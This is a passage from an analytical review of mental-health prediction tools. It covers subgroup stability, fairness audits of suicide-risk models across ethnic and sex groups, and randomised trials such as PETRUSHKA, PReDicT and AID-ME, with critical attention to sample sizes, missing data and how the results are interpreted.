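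For a short-term decision, such as whether to add a sleeping tablet this week, clinicians can measure again if a patient's subgroup may have changed. Catarino and colleagues' term "fluid depressive states" fits this use, since a patient who moves to another state simply gets different help. Some tools depend on change, such as the MoodMon app, which would be useless if a patient's voice never departed from its usual range. A tool for short-term decisions must still give repeatable results over a day or two, because a state that appears and vanishes with the wording of an answer reflects measurement error.

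For treatment that lasts years, retesting is not enough. Each change of a preventive drug brings withdrawal symptoms, new side effects and a risk of relapse, so a clinic cannot switch drugs every time the label changes. If it retested patients once a year with the 85% test and did so, it would needlessly switch about a quarter of the patients whose subgroup had stayed the same. It could instead switch only after two further tests in a row contradicted the old label. For patients whose original label was right and still is, the chance of a needless switch would then fall from 15% to about 2%, provided the errors are independent. Patients who really had changed would switch later, however. If patients often do change within a year, no such rule makes the subgroup a sound basis for choosing a drug they will take for five years.

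## Accuracy across ethnic, sex, age and diagnostic groups

A model's overall AUC mostly reflects its performance in the largest patient group. If 90% of patients are White, a model can look accurate while doing little better than chance for everyone else. Checking each group separately would reveal this, but *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that researchers rarely evaluate clinical risk models even across broad categories of race, age or sex.

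### Suicide deaths in seven American health systems

*Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (Psychiatric News, 2021) describes the best-known check of accuracy across groups in psychiatry, a study by Yates Coley, Gregory Simon and colleagues. By then, the Veterans Health Administration and several other American providers had started using suicide prediction models to guide care, according to the Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2021).

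Coley and colleagues used nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits by 1.4 million people aged 13 or older between 2009 and 2017. Of these people, 768 died by suicide within 90 days of a visit. Many had made several visits, so 3,143 visits were followed by a suicide within that period. The predictors were age, sex, race, ethnicity, insurance, diagnoses, prescriptions, past suicide attempts, previous mental health care and answers to the PHQ-9. The team trained a LASSO logistic regression and a random forest on a random half of the patients and tested them on the other half.

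| Group | Visits followed by suicide | Rate per 10,000 visits | AUC, regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 1.18 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 2.99 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.56 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Not recorded | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

The counts and rates are for the whole dataset, and the AUCs are for the test half. The team had expected the random forest to be more accurate across groups, but it was not.

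The gaps were wider when the team flagged the top tenth of predicted risks. At that cut-off, the regression model identified 62.2% of the visits followed by suicide among White patients, 27.5% among patients with no recorded race and 10.0% among Black patients. The model ranked Black patients fairly well against one another, with an AUC of 0.775, but few of them had predictions high enough to reach the cut-off. Their predictions were probably low because race was among the candidate predictors and the recorded suicide rate after their visits was about a fifth of the rate for White patients.

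Some of these figures are based on very few people. On average, about four visits preceded each death. If that ratio held in every group, the 21 visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients came from about five people, only two or three of them in the test half. The published interval for their AUC, 0.513 to 0.686, is probably too narrow, because several visits by one person provide nearly the same information. The poor result for patients with no recorded race is based on 313 visits, so it is much more reliable and cannot be explained by too few cases alone.

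### Why a model fails one group

An algorithm that minimises total error will mostly fit the largest group. The data included 2,134 visits by White patients and 65 by Black patients that were followed by suicide, so the LASSO keeps predictors that work for White patients. A warning sign specific to Black patients would have to be very strong for the LASSO to keep it despite the penalty.

Outcome records may also be less complete for some groups. *Race/ethnicity and potential suicide misclassification* examined 105,946 American deaths from 2003 to 2005 that officials had recorded as suicide or injury of undetermined intent. The odds of a death being recorded as undetermined were 2.38 times as high for Black people as for White people, and 1.17 times as high for Hispanic people. Some undetermined deaths are accidents, so these ratios do not measure how many suicides are missed, but they suggest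 that suicides are missed more often among Black people.

An ordinary audit cannot detect bias that arises because suicides are recorded less completely in some groups than in others. If 10 in every 10,000 patients die by suicide in each of two groups, but the records capture nine of those deaths in one group and six in the other, a model trained on the records will predict nine and six. Both predictions will appear perfectly calibrated when checked against the same records. More complete outcome data would help. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes a study of written accounts of violent deaths in 37 American states, in which software trained on accounts specific to Black people was better at identifying suicides among them.

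Predictors can mislead too, because diagnoses, prescriptions and past visits depend on the care someone received as well as how ill they were. Coley told The Hospitalist that models built on health records rely on the assumption that "past healthcare patterns accurately reflect actual needs". A nearly blank record produces a low predicted risk whether the patient is well or could not get an appointment. This may explain the results for patients with no recorded race. Walter Wilson, a psychiatrist who chaired a committee on minority mental health, asked whether these patients distrust health services or have too little contact with them for staff to record their race.

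Including more patients would help with the first of these problems but not with biased outcomes or unequal access. Simon said the team could not tell which cause was responsible.

### Three checks for each group

For each group, researchers need to check discrimination, calibration, and sensitivity and specificity at the cut-off the clinic uses. Groups with similar AUCs can still differ in sensitivity or specificity at that cut-off. Healio's *Model performs well in predicting suicide attempts across races, ethnicities* (2023) reports that Papini and colleagues used 1.4 million mental health visits in Northern California to test a model that predicts suicide attempts. The AUC was 0.85 overall and changed little between ethnic groups. But at a specificity of 95%, sensitivity ranged from 28% among American Indian and Alaska Native patients to 48% among Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients.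 American Indian and Alaska Native patients also had the highest rate of attempts, at 19.3 per 1,000 visits compared with 6.5 overall.

A model calibrated for patients with one diagnosis or stage of illness can be miscalibrated for another group whose outcomes differ. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, built models that predict remission after three months on an antipsychotic. The remission rate was 30.5% among patients with established schizophrenia and 67.8% among first-episode patients. The model built on established cases predicted first-episode outcomes better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 63.5%, but it overestimated these patients' risk of staying ill.

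### Why the checks conflict

Even a model whose predicted probabilities are exactly right will usually have different error rates in groups with different event rates. Suppose a model gives every patient a predicted risk of either 10% or 1%, and these predictions are correct in each of two groups of 10,000 patients. The clinic flags everyone with a predicted risk of 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
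| Flagged patients | 2,000 | 500 |
| Events among them | 200 | 50 |
| Unflagged patients | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Events among them | 80 | 95 |
| Event rate in the whole group | 2.8% | 1.45% |
| PPV | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 71% | 34% |
| False positive rate (1 − specificity) | 18.5% | 4.6% |

The tool misses two thirds of cases in group B and wrongly flags members of group A four times as often as members of group B, so members of either group can object to it. To raise sensitivity in group B to 71%, the clinic would have to flag about 5,400 more people in group B, each with a risk of only 1%, which would raise the group's false positive rate to 58%.

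The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let p be a group's event rate, m₁ the average prediction for patients who have the event, and m₀ the average for those who do not. If the model is calibrated, the average prediction equals the event rate:

p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p

Solving for p gives

p = m₀/(1 − m₁ + m₀)

Two groups with the same m₁ and the same m₀ must therefore have the same event rate, unless the model is perfect (m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0). A calibrated model can still have equal error rates in both groups at one cut-off, but then the PPV must be higher in the group with the higher event rate. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) traces impossibility results of this kind to papers by Chouldechova, by Hardt and colleagues and by Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016 and 2017. These papers followed a dispute about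 COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. According to *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health*, critics found that Black defendants were twice as likely as White defendants to be wrongly classed as high risk by COMPAS.

A clinic therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most for each decision. If a flag leads to an offer of help, patients the tool misses don't get that offer, so sensitivity matters most. If a flag can lead to compulsory admission, the false positive rate matters more. If a clinician discusses the probability itself with the patient, it should be calibrated in that patient's group. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models that its developers tried on synthetic data, also selects the measure according to the decision.

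### Audits since 2025, and how little data some contain

In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) examined 755,322 visits at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, 0.15% of which were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. Sensitivity for Black patients was zero in some of their tests, but the primary care test set contained only one Black patient with an attempt, so sensitivity there could only be 0% or 100%. The specialist test set contained twelve. If a model had caught six of the twelve, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would have run from about 25% to 75%. Narrowing that to ten percentage points either side would take about 96 such patients, which would require a specialist test set of roughly 1.2 million visits instead of 152,000.

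The researchers judged fairness by the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio between groups below 0.8 as unfair. Most of their ratios for race, ethnicity and sex were below 0.8. The rule makes no allowance for chance, which matters with only twelve cases. It also penalises accurate predictions when applied to the share of patients flagged, so the hypothetical model above would fail with a ratio of 0.25.

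A tool can also appear more accurate in a small group than it is overall. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) examined veterans involved with the criminal legal system, using data from five months of 2018. REACH VET flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk each month. It missed 82.4% of suicides in this group (interval 57.3% to 97.2%), compared with 98.1% among all patients. Based on the monthly averages, the group had about 17 suicides over the five months, three of them among flagged patients. When attempts were counted as well as deaths, there were about 178 events a month in the group, and REACH VET missed 71.9% of them (interval 68.8% to 74.7%), compared with 85.5% among all patients. Sensitivity was higher in this group partly because it made up 0.8% of patients but 11.8%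 of those flagged, as with group A in the table.

In several studies, models were less accurate for women than for men. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* used a cohort that was 92% male. A model based on administrative data had an AUC of 0.566 for men and 0.494, no better than chance, for women. Adding information on social circumstances raised the AUCs to 0.592 for men and 0.525 for women.

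In the antipsychotic study, the balanced accuracy of the model for established schizophrenia was 71.0% for men and 63.3% for women. Coutts and colleagues report P = 0.000003 for the difference, but they treated the results of 100 cross-validation folds as independent observations when the folds reused the same patients. There were 160 women. If about 30% of them were in remission, as in the whole sample, a rough 95% interval for the difference between men and women is −2 to 17 percentage points. Balanced accuracy was 69.5% for White patients and 66.7% for non-White patients. There were too few Black and Asian patients to examine each group separately. About 96% of the first-episode sample was White.

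*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* tested four models that predict which patients will stop medication for opioid addiction early. In every model, the false positive rate was 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients, and sensitivity was 22 to 25 points higher. The models therefore flagged a larger share of Black patients, whether or not they went on to leave treatment. Gaps by age were 7 to 18 points, and gaps by sex were under 3. The racial gap would give Black patients more support if clinics offered extra help to flagged patients, but it would harm them more if clinics used the predictions to refuse medication.

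Other audits found little difference between groups. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks Among Patients*, a study of people with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids, found similar error rates, AUCs and calibration for Black and White patients. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* reports similar performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity. However, only 899 of its 2 million visits were followed by suicide, so the smallest ethnic groups must have contributed few of these.

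### What a clinic can do about a gap

When a group contributed few cases, it is better to study a service where that group is the majority than to enlarge the same sample, which is slow. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* studied 16,835 patients, 85% of them American Indian, of whom 324 attempted suicide. Vanderbilt's silent run had reported no American Indian patients. Researchers can also make better use of a small number of confirmed outcomes. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) combined 872 patients whose depression status was confirmed with 28,766 whose status was unknown to audit a model that detects depression in hospital notes. The audit found no significant difference between White and non-White patients.

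Recalibrating a model within a group can correct its predicted probabilities for that group if there are enough events, but any undercounting of outcomes will carry over into the new probabilities. Recalibration may also leave error rates unequal between groups. In *KAISEN*'s synthetic data, the method that calibrated better had no clear average effect on the gap in error rates, and its effect varied widely.

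Another option is to build a separate model for the group. Retraining REACH VET for veterans involved with the legal system produced a small gain, but this probably overstates the new model's advantage, because the researchers tested each model on the data they had fitted it to. *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* also found that adding legal involvement as a predictor made no difference, and adding family discord, severe pain and two measures of suicidal behaviour did not help.

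A clinic can instead restrict the tool to groups in which it works, or use it only to add patients to those whom staff already follow up. Both options favour the groups in which the tool works better. If a programme flags 62% of the White patients who are at risk and 10% of the Black patients who are, the extra help goes mostly to White patients. Black patients get less care than before if that help uses staff time they would otherwise have received. Coley argues that health systems should pause before using a model that performs unequally. Pausing is right when help is scarce and the gap is well established. When the evidence for the gap comes from only a handful of cases, the clinic can continue a silent run while it collects more, but staff still have to look for patients at risk in the meantime, and their judgement may also be biased.

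### Ethnicity as a predictor

The argument for using ethnicity as a predictor is that leaving it out can make predictions wrong for everyone. Suppose two ethnic groups of equal size have identical values on every other predictor, but risks of 2% and 4%. A model without ethnicity predicts 3% for both. If the clinic offers help at a predicted risk of 3.5% or more, nobody in the higher-risk group receives it. Leaving ethnicity out also does not stop a model from using it indirectly, because insurance, neighbourhood and past care can partly act as proxies for it.

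The argument against using ethnicity as a predictor is that it mostly stands for circumstances, such as poverty or discrimination, that a model could measure directly. Using it also carries any bias in the outcome records into the predictions. If officials misclassify more suicides among Black people, a model that uses race will underestimate Black patients' risk. A Black patient would then get a lower score than another patient with the same history, and might get no call. Ethnic categories are also broad, and Coley and colleagues found that the information is often missing for the patients at greatest risk.

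The earlier version of REACH VET treated being a man, and especially a White man, as a sign of higher risk, according to The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm to Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024). It left out military sexual trauma, which affects far more women than men, because officials did not consider it one of the strongest predictors. A predictor that matters mainly to a small group will seldom rank among the strongest overall. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the updated version dropped race and ethnicity and added sexual trauma and partner violence.

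The case against using race as a predictor is stronger for suicide deaths in the United States, because the records probably undercount suicides among Black people, which would lead a tool to deny Black patients help. Including ethnicity is easier to defend when services record the outcome equally well in every group and the tool is used only to offer help, although anti-discrimination law may restrict it. Researchers need to collect ethnicity in either case to compare sensitivity and calibration between groups.

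## Trials of whether prediction tools improve patients' outcomes

A model can be accurate in every patient group without improving patients' outcomes. If a model correctly predicts that a woman's depression will not respond to the drug she has just started, the prediction changes her care only if her doctor acts on it and would not have changed the drug anyway. Even then, she benefits only if another treatment works better for her. When a model is used to choose between two drugs, its recommendation is useful only if the predicted difference between them is real.

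A tool's benefit depends on whether it flags the right patients, whether doctors change treatment because of it, and whether the change works, and the losses at each step multiply. For example, a tool might flag 40% of patients as unlikely to respond and be right about 60% of them. Doctors might change the treatment of 65% of flagged patients, compared with 20% of similar patients without the tool, and the change might work for one in four true non-responders. The tool would then raise the response rate by 0.40 × 0.60 × (0.65 − 0.20) × 0.25, or 2.7 percentage points, before subtracting any harm from needless changes. A trial would need nearly 11,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small.

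Researchers running an impact trial can randomise patients, clinicians or whole clinics. Randomising patients needs the fewest people, but a doctor who learns from the tool may start treating the comparison patients the same way. Randomising clinicians avoids this, but clinicians then know their group when they recruit patients, so the two groups of patients may differ from the start. Patients of one clinician also tend to have similar outcomes, so the trial needs more of them.

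### Testing a claim to choose treatments

A model that claims to choose between drugs needs an earlier test. Researchers take a trial that randomly assigned patients to drug A or drug B and fit

score = b₀ + b₁T + b₂x + b₃(T × x)

where the score is depression severity at the end, T is 0 for drug A and 1 for drug B, and x is a characteristic such as insomnia (1 if present, 0 if not). The coefficient b₂ is the effect of insomnia on the outcome with drug A. The treatment-by-predictor interaction, b₃, is how much insomnia changes the difference between the drugs. Say b₁ is 1, b₂ is 4 and b₃ is −3. Patients without insomnia then end up 1 point worse on drug B, and patients with insomnia end up 2 points better on it. Insomnia is a reason to choose drug B only because of b₃, however large b₂ is. *Moderators of remission with interpersonal counselling or drug treatment*, a trial in primary care,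 calls characteristics of this kind moderators.

Interactions are harder to detect than average differences between drugs. If half the patients have insomnia, the standard error of the interaction, b₃, is twice that of the average difference. If scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, a trial needs about 125 patients to detect an average difference of 3 points, 500 to detect an interaction of 3 points, and 2,000 to detect one of 1.5 points. The 130 trials behind PETRUSHKA had a median of 279 participants, according to Ostinelli and colleagues, so few of them could have detected interactions of these sizes on their own.

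With many predictors, researchers can combine the interactions into one recommendation per patient and check it in another randomised trial by comparing patients who happened to get the recommended drug with those who did not. They should also compare following the recommendations with giving everyone the drug that is better on average, because a model that recommends drug B for every patient will appear useful whenever drug B is better on average.

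HMP Global Learning Network's *Biobehavioral Markers May Improve Antidepressant Response* describes a prospective study in which patients whose markers were favourable for sertraline or bupropion responded more often than patients whose markers were unfavourable for both. But patients who took the drug matched to their markers did not do significantly better than patients who took the other one. The study therefore gave no good evidence that the markers could help choose between the drugs.

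Even a real interaction between patients' characteristics and treatment does not show that a tool will improve outcomes, because clinicians may already choose treatments well or may disregard the tool's advice. Researchers therefore have to randomise patients or clinicians to either tool-guided or usual treatment choice.

### The PETRUSHKA trial

Cipriani and colleagues randomised 540 adults with depression at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK, 271 to PETRUSHKA and 269 to usual care. The trial ran from November 2022 to January 2025. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022), limits the trial to people aged 18 to 74 who had taken no antidepressant for four weeks. The trial excluded anyone for whom two drugs had failed in the current episode, and people with bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder or substance use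 disorders, among other conditions.

In the PETRUSHKA group, patients said which side effects they most wanted to avoid. The tool then showed each patient and their doctor its three top-ranked drugs, and they chose one together. In the other group, doctors prescribed as usual. The main outcome was whether the patient had stopped the prescribed drug by eight weeks.

| Outcome | PETRUSHKA | Usual care | Adjusted comparison (95% interval) |
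|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the drug by 8 weeks | 41 of 241 (17%) | 69 of 252 (27%) | Relative risk 0.62 (0.44 to 0.88) |
| Stopped it because of side effects | 22 of 241 (9%) | 39 of 252 (16%) | Relative risk 0.59 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Depression score (PHQ-9) at 24 weeks | 7.1, in 129 people | 9.2, in 129 people | 1.92 points lower (0.78 to 3.06) |
| Anxiety score (GAD-7) at 24 weeks | 4.6, in 133 people | 5.8, in 126 people | 1.39 points lower (0.52 to 2.26) |

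For about every ten patients who used the tool, one more was still taking the first drug at eight weeks. Fewer patients stopping because of side effects accounted for roughly 60% of the difference.

The eight-week analysis leaves out 47 people, 30 from the PETRUSHKA group and 17 from usual care. Twenty of the 47 turned out to be ineligible. If all 47 had stopped their drug, the rates of stopping would have been 26% with PETRUSHKA and 32% with usual care, a difference that chance could explain. That assumption is harsh, but the calculation shows that the result is less secure than its P value of 0.007 suggests.

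Missing data are a much bigger problem at 24 weeks, when only 258 of the 540 patients had a depression score. If the tool did not help the patients without scores, the average benefit across all 540 would be about 0.9 points instead of 1.92. If the missing PETRUSHKA patients were 1.8 points worse than the missing usual-care patients, the average benefit would be zero.

Patients also knew their group, which could have affected both how they rated their symptoms and whether they kept taking a drug they had helped to choose. Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports that assessors who did not know which group each patient was in found no significant difference in symptoms at eight or 24 weeks. The evidence for better mood therefore rests on questionnaires from about half the patients.

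Trials of prediction tools can be blinded. *The PRESIDE (PhaRmacogEnomicS In DEpression) Trial* is the protocol for an Australian trial, with a target of 672 patients, that compares prescribing advice based on patients' genes with advice from standard guidelines. Under the protocol, neither the patients nor their GPs will know which kind of advice they have received.

### Staying on a drug and getting better

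Cipriani defends the main outcome in HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, arguing that staying on a drug for two months shows that the patient tolerates it and may be benefiting. An antidepressant cannot work if the patient stops taking it in the second week, but some patients stay on a drug that does little for them, and others stop because they and their doctor have sensibly switched to a better one. The registered outcome was taking the same drug at eight weeks, so a switch counted against the group in which it happened. Fifteen PETRUSHKA patients and 27 usual-care patients had switched by then, according to Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026).

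Self-rated symptoms did not differ significantly at eight weeks, as one would expect if the tool only kept more people on treatment. If ten more patients in every 100 stay on a drug and each improves by 4 points because of it, the average improvement across all 100 is 0.4 points, which is too small for a trial of this size to detect.

The same arithmetic makes the 24-week result hard to explain. If the average gain of 1.92 points came entirely from the extra patients who stayed on treatment, each of them would have had to improve by more than 18 points, but the average starting score was only 16.6. Either the gap in continuation widened greatly after eight weeks, most of the gain came from people who would have stayed on treatment anyway, or missing data and expectation effects produced much of it. The gain is also about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the average advantage of an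 antidepressant over placebo in trials, which would be surprisingly large for the effect of choosing between antidepressants.

### The model or the conversation

Doctors in the two groups prescribed different drugs. In the PETRUSHKA group, 81% of patients got mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine, while 52% of usual-care patients got sertraline. The benefit could have come from matching drugs to individuals, from favouring a few well-tolerated drugs for nearly everyone, or from the conversation about side effects. The tool gives a third of its weight to the chance of stopping treatment, and on that outcome it ranks the drugs in the same order for every patient. Advising doctors in a leaflet to consider those three drugs first might have achieved part of the benefit without any prediction.

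Cipriani told HCPLive that the trial cannot separate the effect of better matching from that of shared decision-making, and that doing so would take a much larger trial, such as a factorial one. In a factorial trial, researchers would randomise each patient twice, to have the model's predictions or not and to have the structured talk about side effects or not. If the predictions alone reduced the stopping rate from 27% to 22%, about half the effect in the original trial, researchers would need about 2,300 patients to detect the difference. Cipriani's team is designing a double-blind trial to address the question.

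The trial provides even less evidence on whether the tool helps psychiatrists. In primary care, 36 of 226 PETRUSHKA patients stopped their drug, compared with 66 of 234 in usual care. Psychiatric Times reports no significant difference among patients treated by psychiatrists. In an editorial published with the trial, Gregory Simon suggested that psychiatrists know more about the newer drugs, and that patients who seek specialist care may be more motivated to continue. However, subtracting the primary care figures from the totals leaves only 33 patients treated by psychiatrists, of whom 5 of 15 in the PETRUSHKA group and 3 of 18 in usual care stopped. With only eight patients stopping, the comparison is compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or neither.

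### Earlier randomised trials

Researchers tested several related tools before PETRUSHKA. *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment* (Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues, 2021) reports the PReDicT trial, which ran in five European countries. The trial's software asks patients to identify the emotions in pictures of faces, because antidepressants make these judgements more positive before mood improves. An algorithm uses changes in these answers and in symptoms over the first week of treatment to predict whether the patient is responding. If not, the doctor gets advice to raise the dose, switch drugs or add another.

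Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, tested a model in English talking-therapy services. In stepped care, most patients start with guided self-help and move to full psychotherapy only if they need it. Stratified care used data on each patient's symptoms, daily functioning, personality traits, employment and ethnicity in a LASSO model to predict their chance of recovery. Patients with a poor expected outcome were classed as "complex" and went straight to psychotherapy.

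Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, tested a system that combines treatment guidelines with a neural network. The network estimates a patient's chance of remission on each of eight antidepressants and two combinations.

| Trial | Patients analysed | Main outcome | With the tool | Without it | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
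| PETRUSHKA | 493 | Stopped the first drug by 8 weeks | 17% | 27% | 0.007 |
| PReDicT | 913 | Symptoms halved at 8 weeks | 55.9% | 51.8% | 0.25 |
| Stratified care | 802 | Reliable improvement to a depression score below the clinical cut-off at the last session | 52.3% | 45.1% | 0.03 |
| AID-ME | 61 | Remission at the end of the study | 28.6% | 0% | 0.01 |

Each step between prediction and outcome weakened the tool's effect in PReDicT. The algorithm was right only 57.5% of the time. Doctors changed the treatment of 65% of the patients it classed as not responding, compared with 20% of such patients in usual care. Most of these changes were dose increases, which may add little benefit with common antidepressants. The tool did not raise the response rate in this trial, but a more accurate test linked to a better second treatment might. PReDicT aimed partly to prompt early changes of drug, which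 PETRUSHKA's main outcome would have counted as failures.

Browning and colleagues emphasise two secondary results. With the tool, anxiety fell by 0.68 points more at eight weeks on a 21-point scale, and daily functioning was better at 24 weeks, although that benefit had faded by 48 weeks. With more than a dozen comparisons, one or two such findings could easily arise by chance. In *The cost-effectiveness of predictive algorithm guided primary antidepressant treatment*, scores on the EQ-5D-5L, a health-related quality-of-life questionnaire, rose by 0.139 with the tool and 0.140 without it. The probability that the tool was cost-effective ranged from 46% to 59%, depending on the analysis.

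In the stratified care trial, symptoms improved more with stratified care than with stepped care, but the model's predictions may not be the reason. In stratified care, 57% of patients had psychotherapy, compared with 29% in stepped care, and Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that more intensive treatment in general could explain the benefit. They had expected the gain among complex cases, whom the model assigned to psychotherapy. Instead it was significant only among standard cases (58.3% against 48.3%), whom the model assigned to self-help unless their diagnosis called for psychotherapy. The gain among complex cases was 5.6 percentage points, but the trial had only 225 such patients, too few to show whether the two groups really differed.

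A fair test of the model would give the comparison group the same amount of psychotherapy and let clinicians decide who receives it. Stratified care cost about £105 more per patient, or roughly £1,300 to £1,500 per additional recovery. A service might buy the same benefit by expanding psychotherapy without a model.

The result was also only narrowly significant. The trial randomised 30 clinicians, but the researchers analysed the patients as independent after a test found no significant clustering (P = 0.11). With so few clinicians, that test could miss modest clustering. If only 2% of the variation in outcomes lay between clinicians, the P value would rise from 0.03 to about 0.07. The true percentage may be smaller, because other staff delivered the treatment.

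AID-ME had a striking result but few patients, because it ran out of money and stopped early. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of comparison patients to recover. At that rate, the chance of seeing no recoveries among 19 people is about one in seven. Two recoveries in the comparison group instead of none would have raised the P value to about 0.19. Clinicians in the tool group recruited 53 patients, while those in the comparison group recruited 21, which suggests the clinicians with the tool were more enthusiastic. The neural network also tended to favour escitalopram for everyone, so much of any benefit may have come from the guidelines built into the system. Many of the researchers worked for or held shares in the company that made the system, and they call for independent replication.

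Lutz, Deisenhofer and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system in psychological therapy*, randomised 538 therapist-patient pairs at a clinic in Trier, Germany. The system, the Trier Treatment Navigator, recommended a strategy for the first ten sessions, such as focusing on problem-solving or motivation, and alerted therapists to patients at risk of doing badly. Access to the feedback made no significant difference on average. Patients whose therapists followed the recommended strategy did better, by about 0.3 standard deviations, but therapists chose whether to follow it, so this comparison was not randomised. Therapists who followed it may have been more attentive, or their patients easier to treat.

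### Whether PETRUSHKA was the first

These trials contradict the University of Oxford's statement that nobody had shown a mental health prediction tool to be effective before PETRUSHKA. Stratified care improved symptoms, its registered main outcome, more than four years earlier. The Canadian depression guideline, *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, had already described stratified care as effective and cost-effective.

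PETRUSHKA appears to be the first tool for choosing among antidepressants to meet its main outcome in a trial with hundreds of patients. A broader claim would be harder to defend. Stratified care could be discounted because it may have worked by giving people more therapy, which would leave its model unproven, but the same standard would rule out PETRUSHKA, which may have worked through its conversation about side effects.

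### When the answer depends on the follow-up time

Genetic testing can also guide prescribing. Some people carry gene variants that make them break down common antidepressants unusually fast or slowly, and guidelines recommend a different drug or dose for them. *Genotype-Guided Antidepressant Prescribing for Patients With Depression* (Blake, Hines and colleagues, 2026) randomised 1,460 American patients aged eight or older to prescribing guided by such a test or to usual care. The main analysis covered the 692 patients whose variants warranted a change in treatment.

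At three months, the main endpoint, depression scores had fallen by 4.3 points in the tested group and 4.0 points in the usual-care group, and the burden of side effects was similar. At six months, however, 48.3% of the tested group and 39.4% of the usual-care group were in remission.

Josh Peterson, the trial's corresponding author, told Vanderbilt Health that the later remission result should prompt longer studies. A delayed benefit is plausible, since 87% of the 692 patients were already receiving drug treatment and two thirds had been depressed for over two years. But remission was one of several secondary outcomes, and the interval for this result was about 1 to 17 percentage points.

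In an earlier trial among American veterans, the benefit of testing faded rather than arriving late. U.S. Pharmacist's *Pharmacogenomic Testing Yields Positive Results for MDD Patients* reports that the benefit peaked at 12 weeks, and *Pharmacogenomic Testing for Selection of Antidepressant Provides Minimal, If Any, Benefit* (2023) found no significant difference in remission at six months. The most likely explanation for the difference between the trials is a small effect that, by chance, reaches statistical significance at some visits and not others.

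PETRUSHKA's symptom scores also differed between groups only at the later visit. The evidence for a delayed benefit is weaker in PETRUSHKA than in the trial by Blake and colleagues, which had six-month remission data for 91% of the patients in its main analysis. Both trials fixed their main endpoint in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the visit with the best results afterwards. But eight weeks or three months is a short time for a drug that people may take for years, and a trial could reasonably use a later visit as its main endpoint if enough patients remained in the study until then.

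### REACH VET without randomisation

Trials of suicide prevention need far more patients because the outcome is rare. If 4.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide, as with the imagined suicide tool, and help prevents one in five of those attempts, a trial would need to randomise about 14,000 flagged patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Finding that many would mean running the tool on about 270,000 people. Vanderbilt's randomised trial of suicide alerts measured whether clinicians assessed a patient's risk, which takes far fewer patients.

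The Veterans Health Administration introduced REACH VET across its hospitals in 2017 without a randomised trial. Each month, staff review the care of the patients it flags and contact them. Comparing these patients before and after they were flagged would be misleading, because people enter the highest-risk group when they are doing worst, and many would improve without the programme.

In a 2021 evaluation, John McCarthy and colleagues at the agency addressed this with a triple difference. For example, recorded attempts might fall by 5 per 100 among flagged patients in the months after the flag, and by 3 per 100 among patients just below the cut-off. The extra fall of 2 may still reflect how ill the flagged patients were. If the same calculation for a period before the programme gives an extra fall of 1, subtracting it leaves an estimated programme effect of 1 fewer attempt per 100.

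McCarthy and colleagues found that flagged patients attended more outpatient appointments, were more likely to get a new safety plan, and had fewer psychiatric admissions, emergency visits and recorded suicide attempts. They did not find fewer deaths. REACH VET could hardly have made much difference to the total number of suicides, because its monthly flags missed 98.1% of them in the data that Harris and colleagues examined.

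The triple difference removes any influence that affects both risk groups equally, or that affected flagged patients in the same way before the programme, but not the effect of other suicide-prevention work that began in the same years and focused on the highest-risk patients. The evaluation also does not test the model separately from the help. To do that, the agency would have to offer the same help to an equal number of patients chosen in a simpler way, such as by a recent suicide attempt or discharge from a psychiatric ward, and compare the results.

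## Studies of prediction tools in the clinical workflow

Trials such as PETRUSHKA measure whether patients do better when a tool is used. Implementation studies track whether a score calculated from a patient's record affects that patient's care. Problems in this process can cause a tool to fail to reach more patients than its model misclassifies.

### Where a score gets lost

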